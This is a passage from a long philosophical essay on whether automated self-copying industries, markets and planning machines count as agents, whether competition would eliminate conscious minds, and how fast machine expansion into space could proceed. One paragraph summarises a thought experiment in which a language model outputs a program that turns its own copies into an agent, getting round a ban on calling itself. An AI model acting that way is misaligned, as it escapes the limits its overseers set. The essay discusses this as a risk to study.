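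They illustrate this with a mouse on ice. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and three times out of four the mouse ends up on the side it chose. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse slid the wrong way three times out of four, heading right would give it a 30% chance. A mouse that had learned this would head left, whereas a clockwork mouse would keep heading right. The test is fair only if the system can find out about the change, for example over repeated trials.

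If someone replaced a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. The thermostat therefore fails the test on its own but passes it together with the process that created it. According to Kenton and colleagues, most AI systems trained by trial and error are similar, because the training process adapts to a changed world but the finished program, whose settings are fixed, does not. A modern language model is a partial exception, since it can often respond sensibly to a change that someone describes to it.

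Kenton and colleagues conclude that much of a simple agent's goal-directedness often comes from the process that creates it. The same could be true of the mines if their control programs still contained the designers' choices about ore, routes and repairs.

### Whether agency depends on the observer

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without choosing a frame of reference. They start from four conditions for agency: a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. Each condition, they argue, requires a choice that the system does not settle. An observer has to decide, for example, whether a stick is part of the person using it. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of outputting 20 degrees. A program with fixed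 rules adapts if adapting means changing its output with its input, but not if it means changing its rules. They offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later work.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse heading for a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, since the same movements may fit all three. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so that wandering at random would be a perfect strategy for reaching it. When there are two mice, or millions of decision-makers as in an economy, each one's best move can depend on what it thinks the others will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

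These objections show that a claim about agency should state which system, which goal and which changes it concerns, but they don't make the answer arbitrary. A car's speed depends on the frame of reference, yet all observers agree on whether it hits a wall. Observers might disagree about whether the mines "want" steel while agreeing about what the trucks do when someone blocks the road. The trucks might stop, find another route after a delay, or avoid the road before they reach it. To anyone trying to stop the network, which of these the trucks do matters more than whether the mines "want" steel.

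### A replicator, a loop, a market and a company

A lineage of machines and a company each have many members, so we also have to ask whether the group is an agent. Okasha thinks biologists may attribute goals to organisms, but not to evolution itself. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), he adds that an organism's traits must work together towards one end. They don't always do so. For example, some fruit flies carry genes that disable sperm lacking those genes, which helps the genes at the fly's expense.

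The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are agents in their own right. Suppose three directors agree that their company should buy a steelworks only if demand is rising and loans are cheap. One believes both, another believes only that demand is rising, and the third believes only that loans are cheap. Two of the three accept each condition, but two oppose the purchase. To be consistent, the company has to adopt at least one view that most of its directors reject. List and Pettit infer that a group's attitudes can't simply be its members' majority views, although the group needs no mind beyond theirs. A sceptic could reply that the directors still make all the choices, because they choose the procedure that settles the company's views.

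The table applies the comparison by Orseau and colleagues and the test by Kenton and colleagues informally to four systems.

| System | Easier to predict as a device or an agent? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying factory with a fixed description | Device, for anyone who knows the description | Not by itself, though its descendants might if the copies vary |
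| Steel-and-robot loop | Either | Only if its purchasing programs recalculate |
| Bread market | Device | No, though its members would |
| Company | Agent | Yes |

A factory with sensors that makes copies of itself would probably count as an agent under the looser definition in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), which requires only perception, action and a goal of any kind. The paper treats all living things, including bacteria, as agents. The factory's lineage could also pass the test by Kenton and colleagues if selection counts as part of the process that creates each factory. But selection responds only after some factories have failed, and it keeps designs because of their past effects rather than their expected ones.

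The steel loop's purchasing program buys any robot that costs less than 20 tonnes of steel, the amount a robot produces in its lifetime. Suppose a harder ore wears robots out in two years, so that each produces only 8 tonnes. A program with a fixed limit might keep paying 15 tonnes and lose 7 tonnes on every robot. A program that recalculated the limit from the robots' new lifespan would not pay more than 8. The two programs would have made identical purchases before the ore changed, so no score based on past behaviour could have distinguished them.

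The bread market responds to shortages in a fixed way, by raising the price. Suppose people began to treat a rising price as a warning of worse shortages and bought more bread each time it rose. The queues would grow, and the price would keep rising. Someone setting the price to shorten the queues would notice and stop raising it, but the market does not choose its price for the effects. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch says an agent might be a process that cuts across its members' boundaries and survives interference with any one of them. On that looser definition, one could still call such a process an agent.

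A company clearly passes this test for agency. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* merges decision-makers who share exactly the same goal, so whether a company counts as one agent or several depends on its members' goals. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a fault when the procedure merges a person with a robot assistant, but merging might be correct for a company whose staff all really pursued its profit.

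### Spreading without foresight

These systems can grow without planning ahead, but there is an argument that a lack of agency limits how far they can grow. Selection can spread a replicator through surroundings that suit it, and a design that planners left behind can run without them. Eventually, however, conditions change, and new responses have to come from further selection or from planning. If selection is too slow and planners do better, the system either stays limited or becomes an agent.

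Things can spread widely without foresight. Cyanobacteria spread through the oceans and, more than two billion years ago, began adding oxygen to the air. Leafcutter ants and their ancestors have farmed fungus for tens of millions of years. But in nearly four billion years of life on Earth, only humans, who plan, have made steel or launched a rocket.

With humans as the only case, we can't tell whether planning was necessary or was just the first route to succeed. Many human techniques also came from something closer to selection. In the Amazon, some communities make bitter cassava safe to eat by scraping, washing, soaking and boiling it over several days. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that nobody worked this out from first principles, and that people copied their successful neighbours without knowing that the process removes cyanide. Selection among customs may therefore explain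 part of what looks like foresight. But the people who followed these customs could also plan a harvest or a journey, so the case that planning was necessary is strong but not conclusive.

Selection is slow when the replicators are large. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of *E. coli* in flasks that contained citrate, which these bacteria normally can't use when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to use it after about 31,500 generations, by which time it had produced roughly two trillion cells. A million factories that each copied themselves once a year would need about two million years to make as many copies.

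A machine's software can change much faster than its hardware. The self-copying programs that Cicala and colleagues studied went through a million rounds of copying in an ordinary computer, but they only had to survive in the computer's memory. A smelting network that bred control software for a new type of ore could test each version in a real furnace, which would be slow and expensive, or in a simulation, which would be faster. If it used a simulation and then installed the version with the best predicted results, that would be a form of planning, because it would be choosing an action for its expected effects.

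### Running on stored competence

A design can keep working without its planners for short periods, as timers, thermostats and autopilots do. Over longer periods, someone usually has to step in. NASA launched the space probe Voyager 1 in 1977 with routines for handling many kinds of fault. In November 2023 it began sending unreadable data, and its routines couldn't fix the problem. Engineers traced the problem to a failed memory chip, moved the affected code elsewhere, and had readable data again the following April.

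How long stored competence lasts depends on how often something happens that the designers didn't plan for. If an automated site has a 2% chance each year of failing because of such an event, half of all such sites will fail within about 34 years. At 0.02%, half will last nearly 3,500 years. The Moon's surface changes little in that time, so a factory there might run on its original instructions for much longer than one on a river bank.

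Expansion makes surprises more likely, because a growing network uses up the ore it was designed for and moves into places its designers never surveyed. Sites with the same design also tend to fail for the same reasons, so a thousand copies may offer little more protection than one.

Designers could try to provide for everything in advance. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that makes good enough decisions across a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes what in its surroundings. The proof recovers that model from the agent's choices by mixing two sets of conditions in different proportions, finding the proportion at which the best choice switches, and calculating the underlying probabilities from it. A network that coped with almost anything would therefore contain much of a planner's knowledge, but it would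 not necessarily use it to plan, since an enormous table of ready-made responses could in principle contain the same information.

Besides selection and planning, a system can adapt through ordinary learning. Dennett distinguished creatures with fixed responses, creatures that learn by trial and error, and creatures that try out actions in their heads first. A smelter that varied its temperature slightly and kept the settings that produced more steel would need neither offspring nor foresight. That might be enough to handle a gradual change in the ore, but not a failing dam, where the first error destroys the plant.

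The strongest reply to anyone reassured by these limits is that, even if they all hold, they concern how long a system without agency can last, not how much harm it can do. A network that grew by only 2% a year and failed after 300 years would by then be 380 times its original size, and could have taken a great deal of land and water from people.

### When selection favours planners

Selection doesn't always favour planning. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and most organisms do well without one. Some sea squirts have a simple brain as swimming larvae and lose most of it once they settle on a rock.

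For machines, too, the need for planning would depend on how often conditions change. Suppose a network without planning grows by 20% in an ordinary year but loses 90% of its factories in a year when conditions change. Another network spends part of its output on planning, so it grows by only 15% a year but loses nothing when conditions change. The planning network grows faster in the long run if changes come more often than about once every 58 years. If a change destroyed only half of the other network's factories, the threshold would be about once every 21 years. Competitors that plan can also make changes more frequent, by buying up ore or finding cheaper methods, so a few planners could make planning worthwhile for the rest.

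Planners can spread in this way only if some already exist. A fleet of identical smelters with perfect error correction would never produce one, even if it would be useful. Animals took hundreds of millions of years to evolve elaborate planning, but a machine economy could start with software that already plans and copy it between sites in minutes. The argument is therefore much stronger for an economy that inherits such software than for mines run by simple controllers.

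Planners don't have to expand as fast as they can, either. A planner that considered what its steel was for might stop making it, and its rivals would then outgrow it. Selection would favour planners that were good at finding ore but never considered the purpose of the steel.

*Intelligence or Evolution?* (Ramana Kumar, 2021) contrasts two broad explanations for how the future might turn out. Either someone wanted it that way, or selection favoured it. A single history can need both. Selection might fill an economy with planning machines without anyone having wanted that, and some of those machines might later foresee where competition was leading and agree to restrain it. From then on, their aims would explain more of what happened, and selection less.

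### Why people might build planners anyway

Most of this argument would hardly matter if people were going to fill the economy with planning machines anyway. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered whether they would. He used "agentic planning" to mean making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. A thermostat or a forest fire doesn't do this, even though both can bring about the same result from many starting points.

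Carlsmith saw several reasons to doubt that automation would need planning. Translating text or classifying proteins doesn't seem to require plans, and a specialised factory machine may work better without them. Developers might avoid building systems that plan because such systems are risky or might deserve moral concern. He also thought people had a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. Many would once have expected writing complex code or playing the video game StarCraft to require high-level planning, but it was unclear whether the programs that did these things planned at all.

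He gave more weight to the reasons on the other side, above all that planning is useful. Selling a product or running an experiment means choosing actions for their results, often with few chances to practise. Training a general planner and then adapting it to particular jobs might also be cheaper than automating each job separately. Planning might also appear even if no one tried to produce it.

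Some evidence supports this last possibility. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues examined a network from the chess program Leela that had learned to pick strong moves without a separate search. They found that in some positions the network represented the move it would make two turns later, and that this affected which move it chose next. Chess has fixed rules and a clear goal, so the result doesn't show how often planning appears in other systems.

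Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that optimisation itself is dangerous, because very good answers bring dangerous actions within reach even when nothing involved wants to cause harm. In its thought experiment, a language model with no wants outputs a program that would turn copies of the model into an agent. Banning the model from calling itself might not help, because the program could call a different model instead. Even if the user asked only for advice on running a paperclip factory, good enough advice could lead to self-copying nanotechnology, which the wrong instructions could turn into a weapon. Advice on making better computers could also help someone else build a dangerous AI sooner.

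In these examples, though, a person or another system still has to act on the answer. Veedrac accepts that people can hold back more easily when no agent is involved, and expects strong optimisers to do their worst damage through agents because agents are effective tools. That supports Carlsmith's point about usefulness. Carlsmith and Veedrac differ mainly over what to watch for. A company following Carlsmith would check whether a system makes plans and understands its situation, while one following Veedrac would also worry about a system that does neither but gives extraordinarily good answers.

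The essay compares this with human evolution. Natural selection made people care about their children because doing so spread genes, but it didn't make people aim to spread their genes as widely as possible. If people settle other planets, they will do it for reasons of their own. A process without aims produced agents whose aims don't simply copy what it selected for. An economy that selects machines for profit might likewise produce machines that pursue something else.

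One of Carlsmith's reasons for doubt was that the AI systems of 2021 mostly didn't plan or didn't understand their situation. That reason is much weaker now that companies build and sell systems for long tasks. In 2025 the research organisation METR estimated that the length of tasks leading AI systems could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It measured length by how long a task takes a skilled person, and most of the tasks involved software. By February 2026, one model could manage Andon Labs' simulated vending business for a simulated year.

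The machines that dig, smelt and carry still rely largely on fixed controllers, and a network run only by such controllers could lack agency throughout. But if current development continues, more of the programs that decide what to dig and where to send it will choose actions for their expected effects. "Without agency" would then describe the economy as a whole more often than its parts, as it already does for the bread market. Such an economy would escape many of the limits on selection and stored competence. If the ore ran out or a government closed a road, the programs at each site could work around the problem, even though no one had chosen the economy's overall direction.

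## Whether competition would remove conscious minds

An economy run by planning machines could contain a great deal of thinking without any conscious experience. In his 2004 essay discussing evolution-proof replicators, Bostrom described how competition might produce such an economy even from one that began full of conscious minds.

### The mindless outsourcers

His story begins with "uploads", human minds running on computers. Technicians make one by freezing a brain, slicing it, scanning the slices and simulating the resulting map of neurons. An upload can copy itself almost instantly. Later, engineers learn to separate a mind's faculties into modules and to connect modules taken from different minds. Uploads then start to buy what they used to do for themselves. One rents an arithmetic module when it does its accounts, hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally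 pays an "executive module" to read its goals and manage its affairs. Uploads that go on doing their own thinking may enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they earn less than uploads that hire modules.

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Engineers can separate mental faculties and build them to common standards, so that modules from different minds work together.
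2. A mind that buys these faculties works more efficiently than one that supplies them all itself.
3. More efficient minds earn more and make more copies of themselves.
4. The assemblies of modules that result are not conscious.

If all four hold, conscious minds become steadily rarer, although nobody set out to remove them. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares the result to a Disneyland without children. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines are conscious and their lives go well.

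Bostrom doesn't claim that any of this will happen. He disputes the belief that we can trust evolution to lead somewhere good because it has done so until now. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before intelligent observers evolve. Every observer would still see a long record of progress, because observers exist only on the remaining 0.1%.

In another scenario, which Bostrom calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes life good. Love, jokes, music and friendship take time, and the minds that multiply fastest might be those that spend all their time on repetitive work for tiny gains in output. People enjoy such pleasures because a taste for them once helped their ancestors to reproduce. But few men now donate to sperm banks, even though donating would be a way to have many more descendants. Bostrom concludes that human tastes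 no longer fit human circumstances and that selection would eventually change them. Uploads could double in number within days, so their tastes might change quickly.

The workers in this scenario might not be unhappy. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, notes that selection would probably favour minds that like working, and asks whether happiness makes people work harder. In the discussion below it, one participant argued that poor uploads need never feel hunger, cold or sickness and could live in what we would consider luxury. Another replied that minds indifferent to their surroundings would outcompete such uploads by putting all their attention into the job.

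### Two senses of being outcompeted

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for beings that remain conscious and continue activities valued for their own sake. Competition could drive them to extinction, or they could survive, and even flourish, as a shrinking fraction of everything that exists.

Suppose a conscious population and an unconscious one start at the same size, and the conscious one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 20%. After a century there are about 14,000 times as many conscious beings as at the start, and none of them has lost anything. But the unconscious population is about 6,000 times as large as the conscious one, whose share of the total has fallen from half to less than 0.02%.

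Now suppose there is room for only a billion beings, and the unconscious population gains on the conscious one by the same ratio each year as before. If both populations start at 500 million, about 166,000 conscious beings remain after a century, and the last disappears after about 240 years. The conscious population shrinks because the limited room means the unconscious population can grow only by displacing it.

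Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could protect their property from far more powerful rivals in the long run. Even if they could, he would call the outcome a disaster, because the rivals would have used up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. This judgement depends on whether the conscious population would ever have used those resources. Bostrom accepts that unconscious robots could leave conscious beings better off by increasing the total supply of resources. However, a population growing by 10% a year needs ten times the resources after about 24 years, so it would soon want whatever the robots had taken.

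A society that expected its competitors to overtake it might also give up its holidays and poetry to keep pace, even before it fell behind.

### Whether human-like minds would remain the best unit

Outsourcing saves nothing if the modules don't fit together. Bostrom concedes that a mathematics module might work properly only with a language module tailored to it, and both only with a matching executive module. Standardised modules would then not work properly, and the most efficient bundle of abilities might be roughly the size of a human mind. The economist Ronald Coase explained the size of companies in a similar way in 1937, arguing that a company does for itself whatever would cost more to find, negotiate and check on the market.

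For example, an upload might need ten seconds to do a calculation that a rented module does in one. If describing the problem and checking the answer take another twelve seconds, the upload should do the calculation itself. If a faster connection cuts the twelve seconds to two, it should rent the module. Bostrom expects changes of this kind. Human faculties may come bundled together only because brains can't copy a faculty at will or send large amounts of data to other brains, and computers can do both.

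General-purpose language models have displaced many programs that engineers built separately for translation, summarising and answering questions, which suggests that combining abilities in one system is often an advantage. But developers also connect these models to calculators, search engines and one another, so the evidence from AI so far is mixed. Neither trend favours human-like minds in particular. An efficient system with many abilities could be as complex as a human brain and work on quite different principles, and we couldn't tell from its efficiency alone whether it was conscious.

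It is also hard to say at what point outsourcing would remove experience. Using calculators and satellite navigation does not make people less conscious. Bostrom compares the assemblies of modules to companies and states, which most people believe have no consciousness beyond that of their members. But the members of a company are conscious, and some of the modules might be too. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if consciousness is purely material, the United States as a whole is probably conscious, because it takes in information, monitors itself and responds flexibly to its surroundings. Most people find that conclusion absurd, but avoiding it requires a theory of which systems are conscious, and the fourth premise depends on such a theory too.

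### What consciousness is for

According to *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (2025), consciousness may have evolved because it is useful, may be an inseparable part of something else useful, or may be a useless by-product.

If consciousness is a useless by-product, it is like the redness of blood. Haemoglobin is red, but the colour doesn't help it carry oxygen, and octopuses, which use a copper-based pigment, have blue blood. Competition would neither protect such a feature nor work against it, and the feature would disappear when a more efficient design left out whatever produced it. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* describes two views that point this way, one that most behaviour doesn't require consciousness and the other that consciousness has no effects at all. It sets both aside and assumes that consciousness helps animals adapt,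 mainly because that assumption leads to testable predictions. Testability is a good reason to design experiments around the assumption, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

In *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) doubt that consciousness is only a by-product. Selection acts only on outward effects, so if consciousness evolved for a purpose, a creature without it must fail at something. It might pull its paw from a thorn, for instance, but never learn to avoid the bush. The proposed functions they review include learning for the future, assembling the recent past into a coherent present, and choosing between needs. An animal that is hungry, thirsty and in danger has to weigh needs that have nothing in common, and it could compare them by how pleasant or unpleasant each one feels. *The value of consciousness* similarly treats experience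 as a signal of how good or bad a state is for the organism, and adds that the signal feels like something only when other systems in the organism use it.

Even if consciousness does such a job in animals, something else might do it in machines. Fitch and colleagues compare studying consciousness to studying flight. Feathers help birds to fly, but bats and helicopters fly without them. Firms already have a common currency in money. The purchasing program in the steel loop compares robots, chips and repairs by their prices, and hardly anyone would think it feels pain when a price is high.

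But perhaps any system that weighs its needs in the right way does feel something. According to *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026), organisms feel only those needs that they are unsure of meeting and have to act on deliberately. The need to breathe, for example, normally goes unnoticed but can become conscious. The researchers have developed an artificial agent that ranks its needs on this principle in a changing environment. If such ranking is enough for feeling, competition would be unlikely to remove feeling, because almost any independent machine with several uncertain needs would benefit from ranking them. If feeling requires something more, the agent is an example of a machine that ranks its needs without feeling them. We can't tell which is true from how well the agent performs.

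Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, argue that machines can do without one part of consciousness. When a mammal plans ahead, it imagines a predator using some of the same brain circuits that it uses to see one, and those circuits can set off ancient reflexes. Unless the brain keeps track of what is real and present, thinking about a predator could send the animal running. Sritriratanarak and Garcia call this ability experiential awareness, and say that engineers can avoid the need for it by building planners without the reflexes. They take no position on whether it involves any feeling, so their argument doesn't show that machines can do without feeling. The argument also applies better to machines designed from scratch than to uploads, which would copy the reflexes.

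Some of the best evidence that skill can exist without experience comes from blindsight. People with damage to the visual cortex may insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet respond correctly to objects there when asked to guess. After surgeons removed her visual cortex, a monkey called Helen could still guide much of her behaviour by sight. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey (2025), who studied Helen, takes blindsight as a model of how most animals perceive the world, and thinks that felt experience evolved late. He also believes that felt experience brings important benefits by making what happens to an animal matter to it, but an ore truck could probably operate without those benefits.

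In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect competition to favour consciousness in more capable machines. They accept that intelligence and consciousness could in principle occur separately, but find that the features leading theories associate with consciousness closely overlap with those that general intelligence needs. On global workspace theory, for example, a conscious system makes information available to many of its parts at once, which would also help it deal with unfamiliar problems. If the overlap reflects a real connection, competition to build generally intelligent machines would produce conscious ones as a side effect. Bostrom's outsourcers might still lack consciousness, since they could divide the work among modules that each do one thing.

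### Consciousness as a costly signal

People value many things with little obvious use, such as dancing, joking and writing poetry. One evolutionary explanation is that these activities show off qualities that are hard to fake, as a peacock's tail does. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry such a tail, so a peahen can rely on it as a sign of health. If future minds also had to prove their worth to one another, play and perhaps consciousness might survive as ways of doing so.

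Bostrom is sceptical. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying don't need. Advanced minds would probably also have more efficient ways to establish trust. Banks already rely more on a borrower's financial records than on signs of wealth such as a watch, and in future an auditor might inspect a mind directly. Some costly signals aren't worth preserving anyway. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed for status by publicly destroying their own wealth.

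Consciousness is also harder to use as a signal than poetry, because a signal works only if others can detect it and there is no agreed way to detect consciousness. Language models already write verse that many readers enjoy, so a market that rewarded poems might preserve poetry without preserving conscious poets. Direct inspection would help only if the inspectors knew what to look for and their clients were willing to pay for it.

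### Whether digital minds could be conscious at all

Bostrom's outsourcers can lose consciousness only if uploads are conscious to begin with. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that uploads would be conscious, because consciousness depends on the right computational structures, which silicon can provide just as neurons can. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or more like living things.

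If Seth is right, people would lose consciousness when they were uploaded, before any outsourcing began. Competition could still be the cause, because it would reward those who gave up their bodies. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* quotes Seth as conceding that physical robots could have real needs for energy and for keeping themselves intact, so on his view the self-repairing mines might be closer to consciousness than a chatbot.

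Whether competition would preserve living tissue depends on why biology matters to consciousness. Some think it matters because of what living tissue is made of. On that view, a computer could process the same information as a brain and behave identically without being conscious. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, argue that no experiment could support this view. If surgeons replaced part of a patient's brain with a chip that did the same job, the patient would go on reporting the same experiences. If the view is right, competition would give no reason to keep conscious brains, because a cheaper computer could do everything they did.

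Others think biology matters because living tissue can process information in ways that machines can't. Living tissue might then survive competition wherever those abilities were worth the resources they required. Klatzmann and Doerig consider this version testable, but find little evidence so far that any uniquely biological feature is crucial for consciousness.

Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical pattern of causes and effects, so a computer simulating a brain might lack the brain's consciousness because its circuits are connected differently. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies that this objection depends on the theory's disputed claim that a system can be conscious at only one level of description. If a system can be conscious at more than one level, the objection is much weaker. *Consciousness in Artificial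 Intelligence?* (2025) points out that even people who deny that computation is enough for consciousness can accept that machines with suitable hardware could be conscious. A firm that chose its chips for speed and price could therefore create or remove consciousness without knowing it.

Chandaria and colleagues built a statistical model to show how much the answer depends on such assumptions. The resulting probability that current language models are capable of consciousness ranged from below 1% to about 80%. They warn that these figures illustrate this sensitivity and don't represent an established range.

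### What might arise within the economy

Alexander accepted most of Bostrom's argument but suggested another way for consciousness to return. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he imagined an economy after a long period of competition, in which the traders are microscopic, extremely fast and always have to take the most profitable action. To an outsider, a region full of them would look like matter that obeyed unfamiliar laws of physics.

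Simple laws can produce complicated things. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid world like von Neumann's, but each square has only two possible states instead of 29. It has no rules for moving or copying, yet some patterns travel across the grid and others copy themselves. Alexander proposed that patterns of trade might likewise start to copy themselves, vary and evolve, and after a very long time give rise to beings that think. The economy would be those beings' natural world. No trader would have to give up any profit, so competition among traders would not prevent this.

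Alexander labelled the later parts of his essay "total crackpottery" and said they should have been science fiction. A commenter asked why competition wouldn't remove the new creatures' conscious minds as it had the traders', and the essay itself allows that this might happen.

The experiments with self-copying programs give his idea a little support, but replicators arose in only some programming languages, and an efficient economy may not favour them. Markets also tend to destroy regular patterns. If prices rise every Tuesday, traders buy on Monday and the pattern disappears. A pattern could last long enough to evolve only if no trader could profit from disrupting it. Even if thinking beings did evolve, they would be conscious only if consciousness can exist in patterns of trade, which Seth would presumably deny.

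### The value of a world without experience

Bostrom's argument also depends on the claim that a world in which nobody experiences anything contains nothing of worth. He supports this by pointing out that people close a company that no longer benefits anyone, or delete a computer program, without thinking that they have wronged it. He suggests that most of us would feel the same about destroying even an alien structure as complex as a human brain, unless we thought it could have experiences.

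Philosophers have disagreed about whether a world that no one experiences can have value. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore imagined two worlds that no one could ever see, one very beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. Henry Sidgwick had held that beauty is not worth producing apart from anyone's possible experience of it, and by 1912 Moore himself had come to think that nothing is good in itself unless it contains some feeling. On Moore's earlier view, a world of elegant machinery could have value even with no conscious minds in it. But that view offers little reassurance, because competition selects machinery for its efficiency, and a lot of efficient machinery is ugly.

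Robin Hanson, whose economy of copied minds Alexander drew on, advises people not to disown their descendants too quickly. Foragers were appalled by how farmers lived, and farmers by industrial life. He recommends first looking at a future era from the point of view of those who live in it, to see what they enjoy and are proud of. This is a fair reply to hasty judgements about the hard-working minds of "All-Work-And-No-Fun", but it doesn't help defend the mindless outsourcers, who by assumption enjoy nothing.

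Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini raise a bigger challenge in *AI Wellbeing*, where they defend the idea that unconscious agents could have lives that go well or badly. On one common theory, a person's life goes well when her desires are fulfilled, even if she never finds out. For example, a novelist who wants to be read after her death gets what she wanted if people read her books then. On another theory, knowledge and achievement are good for whoever has them, whether or not they bring pleasure. If unconscious machines can have desires, knowledge or achievements, both theories seem to imply that they can have welfare. Bostrom and Shulman also leave room for digital minds to have moral status on grounds other than sentience or sapience.

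It is hard to say which systems have desires that count towards welfare. A thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room to be at 20 degrees, and the steel company's purchasing program behaves as if it wanted cheap robots. If that is enough for welfare, an ascended economy that doubles every four years may be a great success for those who live in it. If it is not enough, defenders of the idea have to say what a real desire involves beyond reliable pursuit of a goal, and feeling is the most obvious answer. Requiring sapience instead would exclude the thermostat, but it would also exclude the planners that competition seems likely to favour, because they do not reflect on what their steel is for.

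An unconscious economy could also matter through its effects on conscious beings. Machines without experience that pursued what people care about might protect conscious beings, or create new ones and look after them. The outcome would then depend more on the machines' aims than on whether they felt anything. Bostrom's outsourcers are unlikely to do this, because selection has shaped them to earn money and copy themselves, and looking after anyone else is an expense.

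A world without conscious minds would also contain no suffering. Chandaria and colleagues cite the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that conscious AI systems, copied in large numbers and run at high speed, could suffer on an unprecedented scale. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience, so a million copies of a miserable worker would together suffer a million times as much as one. They also think we should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable even if those minds would approve of being created, because a designer could build in that approval.

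Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering might therefore prefer the mindless outsourcers to "All-Work-And-No-Fun". So might someone who simply adds up the good and the bad, if the workers' lives contained more bad than good. Their world would then total less than zero, while an empty world would score zero. The philosopher David Benatar goes further, arguing that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who misses out. On that view, an empty world would be better than one full of people who were happy most of the time.

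Most people reject Benatar's conclusion, and the comparison changes if the conscious minds that competition removes have good lives. Even people who accept his conclusion have reason to worry about how conscious minds would disappear. If machines took the land and energy that people need, the last conscious generations might suffer a great deal before dying out.

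## Expansion beyond Earth

Machines that would otherwise take the land and energy people need might do less harm if they could get both elsewhere. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and the asteroids are uninhabited. But exponential growth would use up the solar system's resources quickly, and an industry that spread to other stars would soon be out of reach of anyone who wanted to stop it.

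### How soon growth would run out of room

Suppose an automated industry starts with ten billion kilograms of machinery, the mass of 100,000 of NASA's lunar factories, and grows at the steel loop's 20% a year. Earth's mass is about 6 × 10^24 kilograms, and the industry would reach it after

ln(6 × 10^24 / 10^10) / ln 1.2 ≈ 187 years

If the industry's mass grew by 2% a year, it would take about 1,700 years to match Earth's. The Sun's planets together have about 450 times Earth's mass, but at 20% a year the industry would grow from Earth's mass to that total in only about 34 years. To keep growing at 20%, it would need more mass than all the stars in the Milky Way by year 400. Nothing it launched could have travelled more than 400 light-years by then, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across.

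Bostrom points out that even colonising in every direction at the speed of light would increase resources only polynomially. After *t* years, the volume within reach is proportional to *t*³, so it grows by about 3/*t* a year. That is 3% in year 100, 0.3% in year 1,000 and 0.03% in year 10,000. In practice the rate would fall even lower, because the Milky Way is a thin disc and the expansion would soon reach its top and bottom.

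Growth of 20% a year must therefore end within a few centuries, wherever the industry goes. Far behind the frontier, all resources are already claimed, so one factory can multiply only by using material or energy that another could have used. Bostrom draws the same conclusion about minds that copy themselves freely. Their numbers would grow faster than any economy, and average income would fall until it barely covered survival. Expanding into space would delay competition for resources by a few hundred years, after which the colonies would compete with each other.

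### The dispute over self-copying probes

A system would need the fewest resources to spread if it used von Neumann probes, which are machines that land on an asteroid or moon, build copies of themselves from the material there, and send the copies to other stars.

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that if other civilisations existed in our galaxy, they would have reached Earth by now. Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II* reports his estimate that ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in 650,000 years, or in two million if each colony took time to establish itself before building more ships. The physicist Frank Tipler extended the argument to self-copying probes in 1980. He answered the objection that so many probes would cost too much by saying that a civilisation need build only a few, and the rest would go out "with no further expense to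 the original species" (quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell*, 2026).

Tipler estimated that self-replicating probes would fill the Galaxy within 300 million years. If anyone had launched one earlier than that, its copies should be here by now. He inferred from their absence that nobody had, and called his paper "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist". He assumed a probe about as intelligent as a person, but his argument applies to any machine that can travel, land and copy itself, whether it plans or follows stored instructions.

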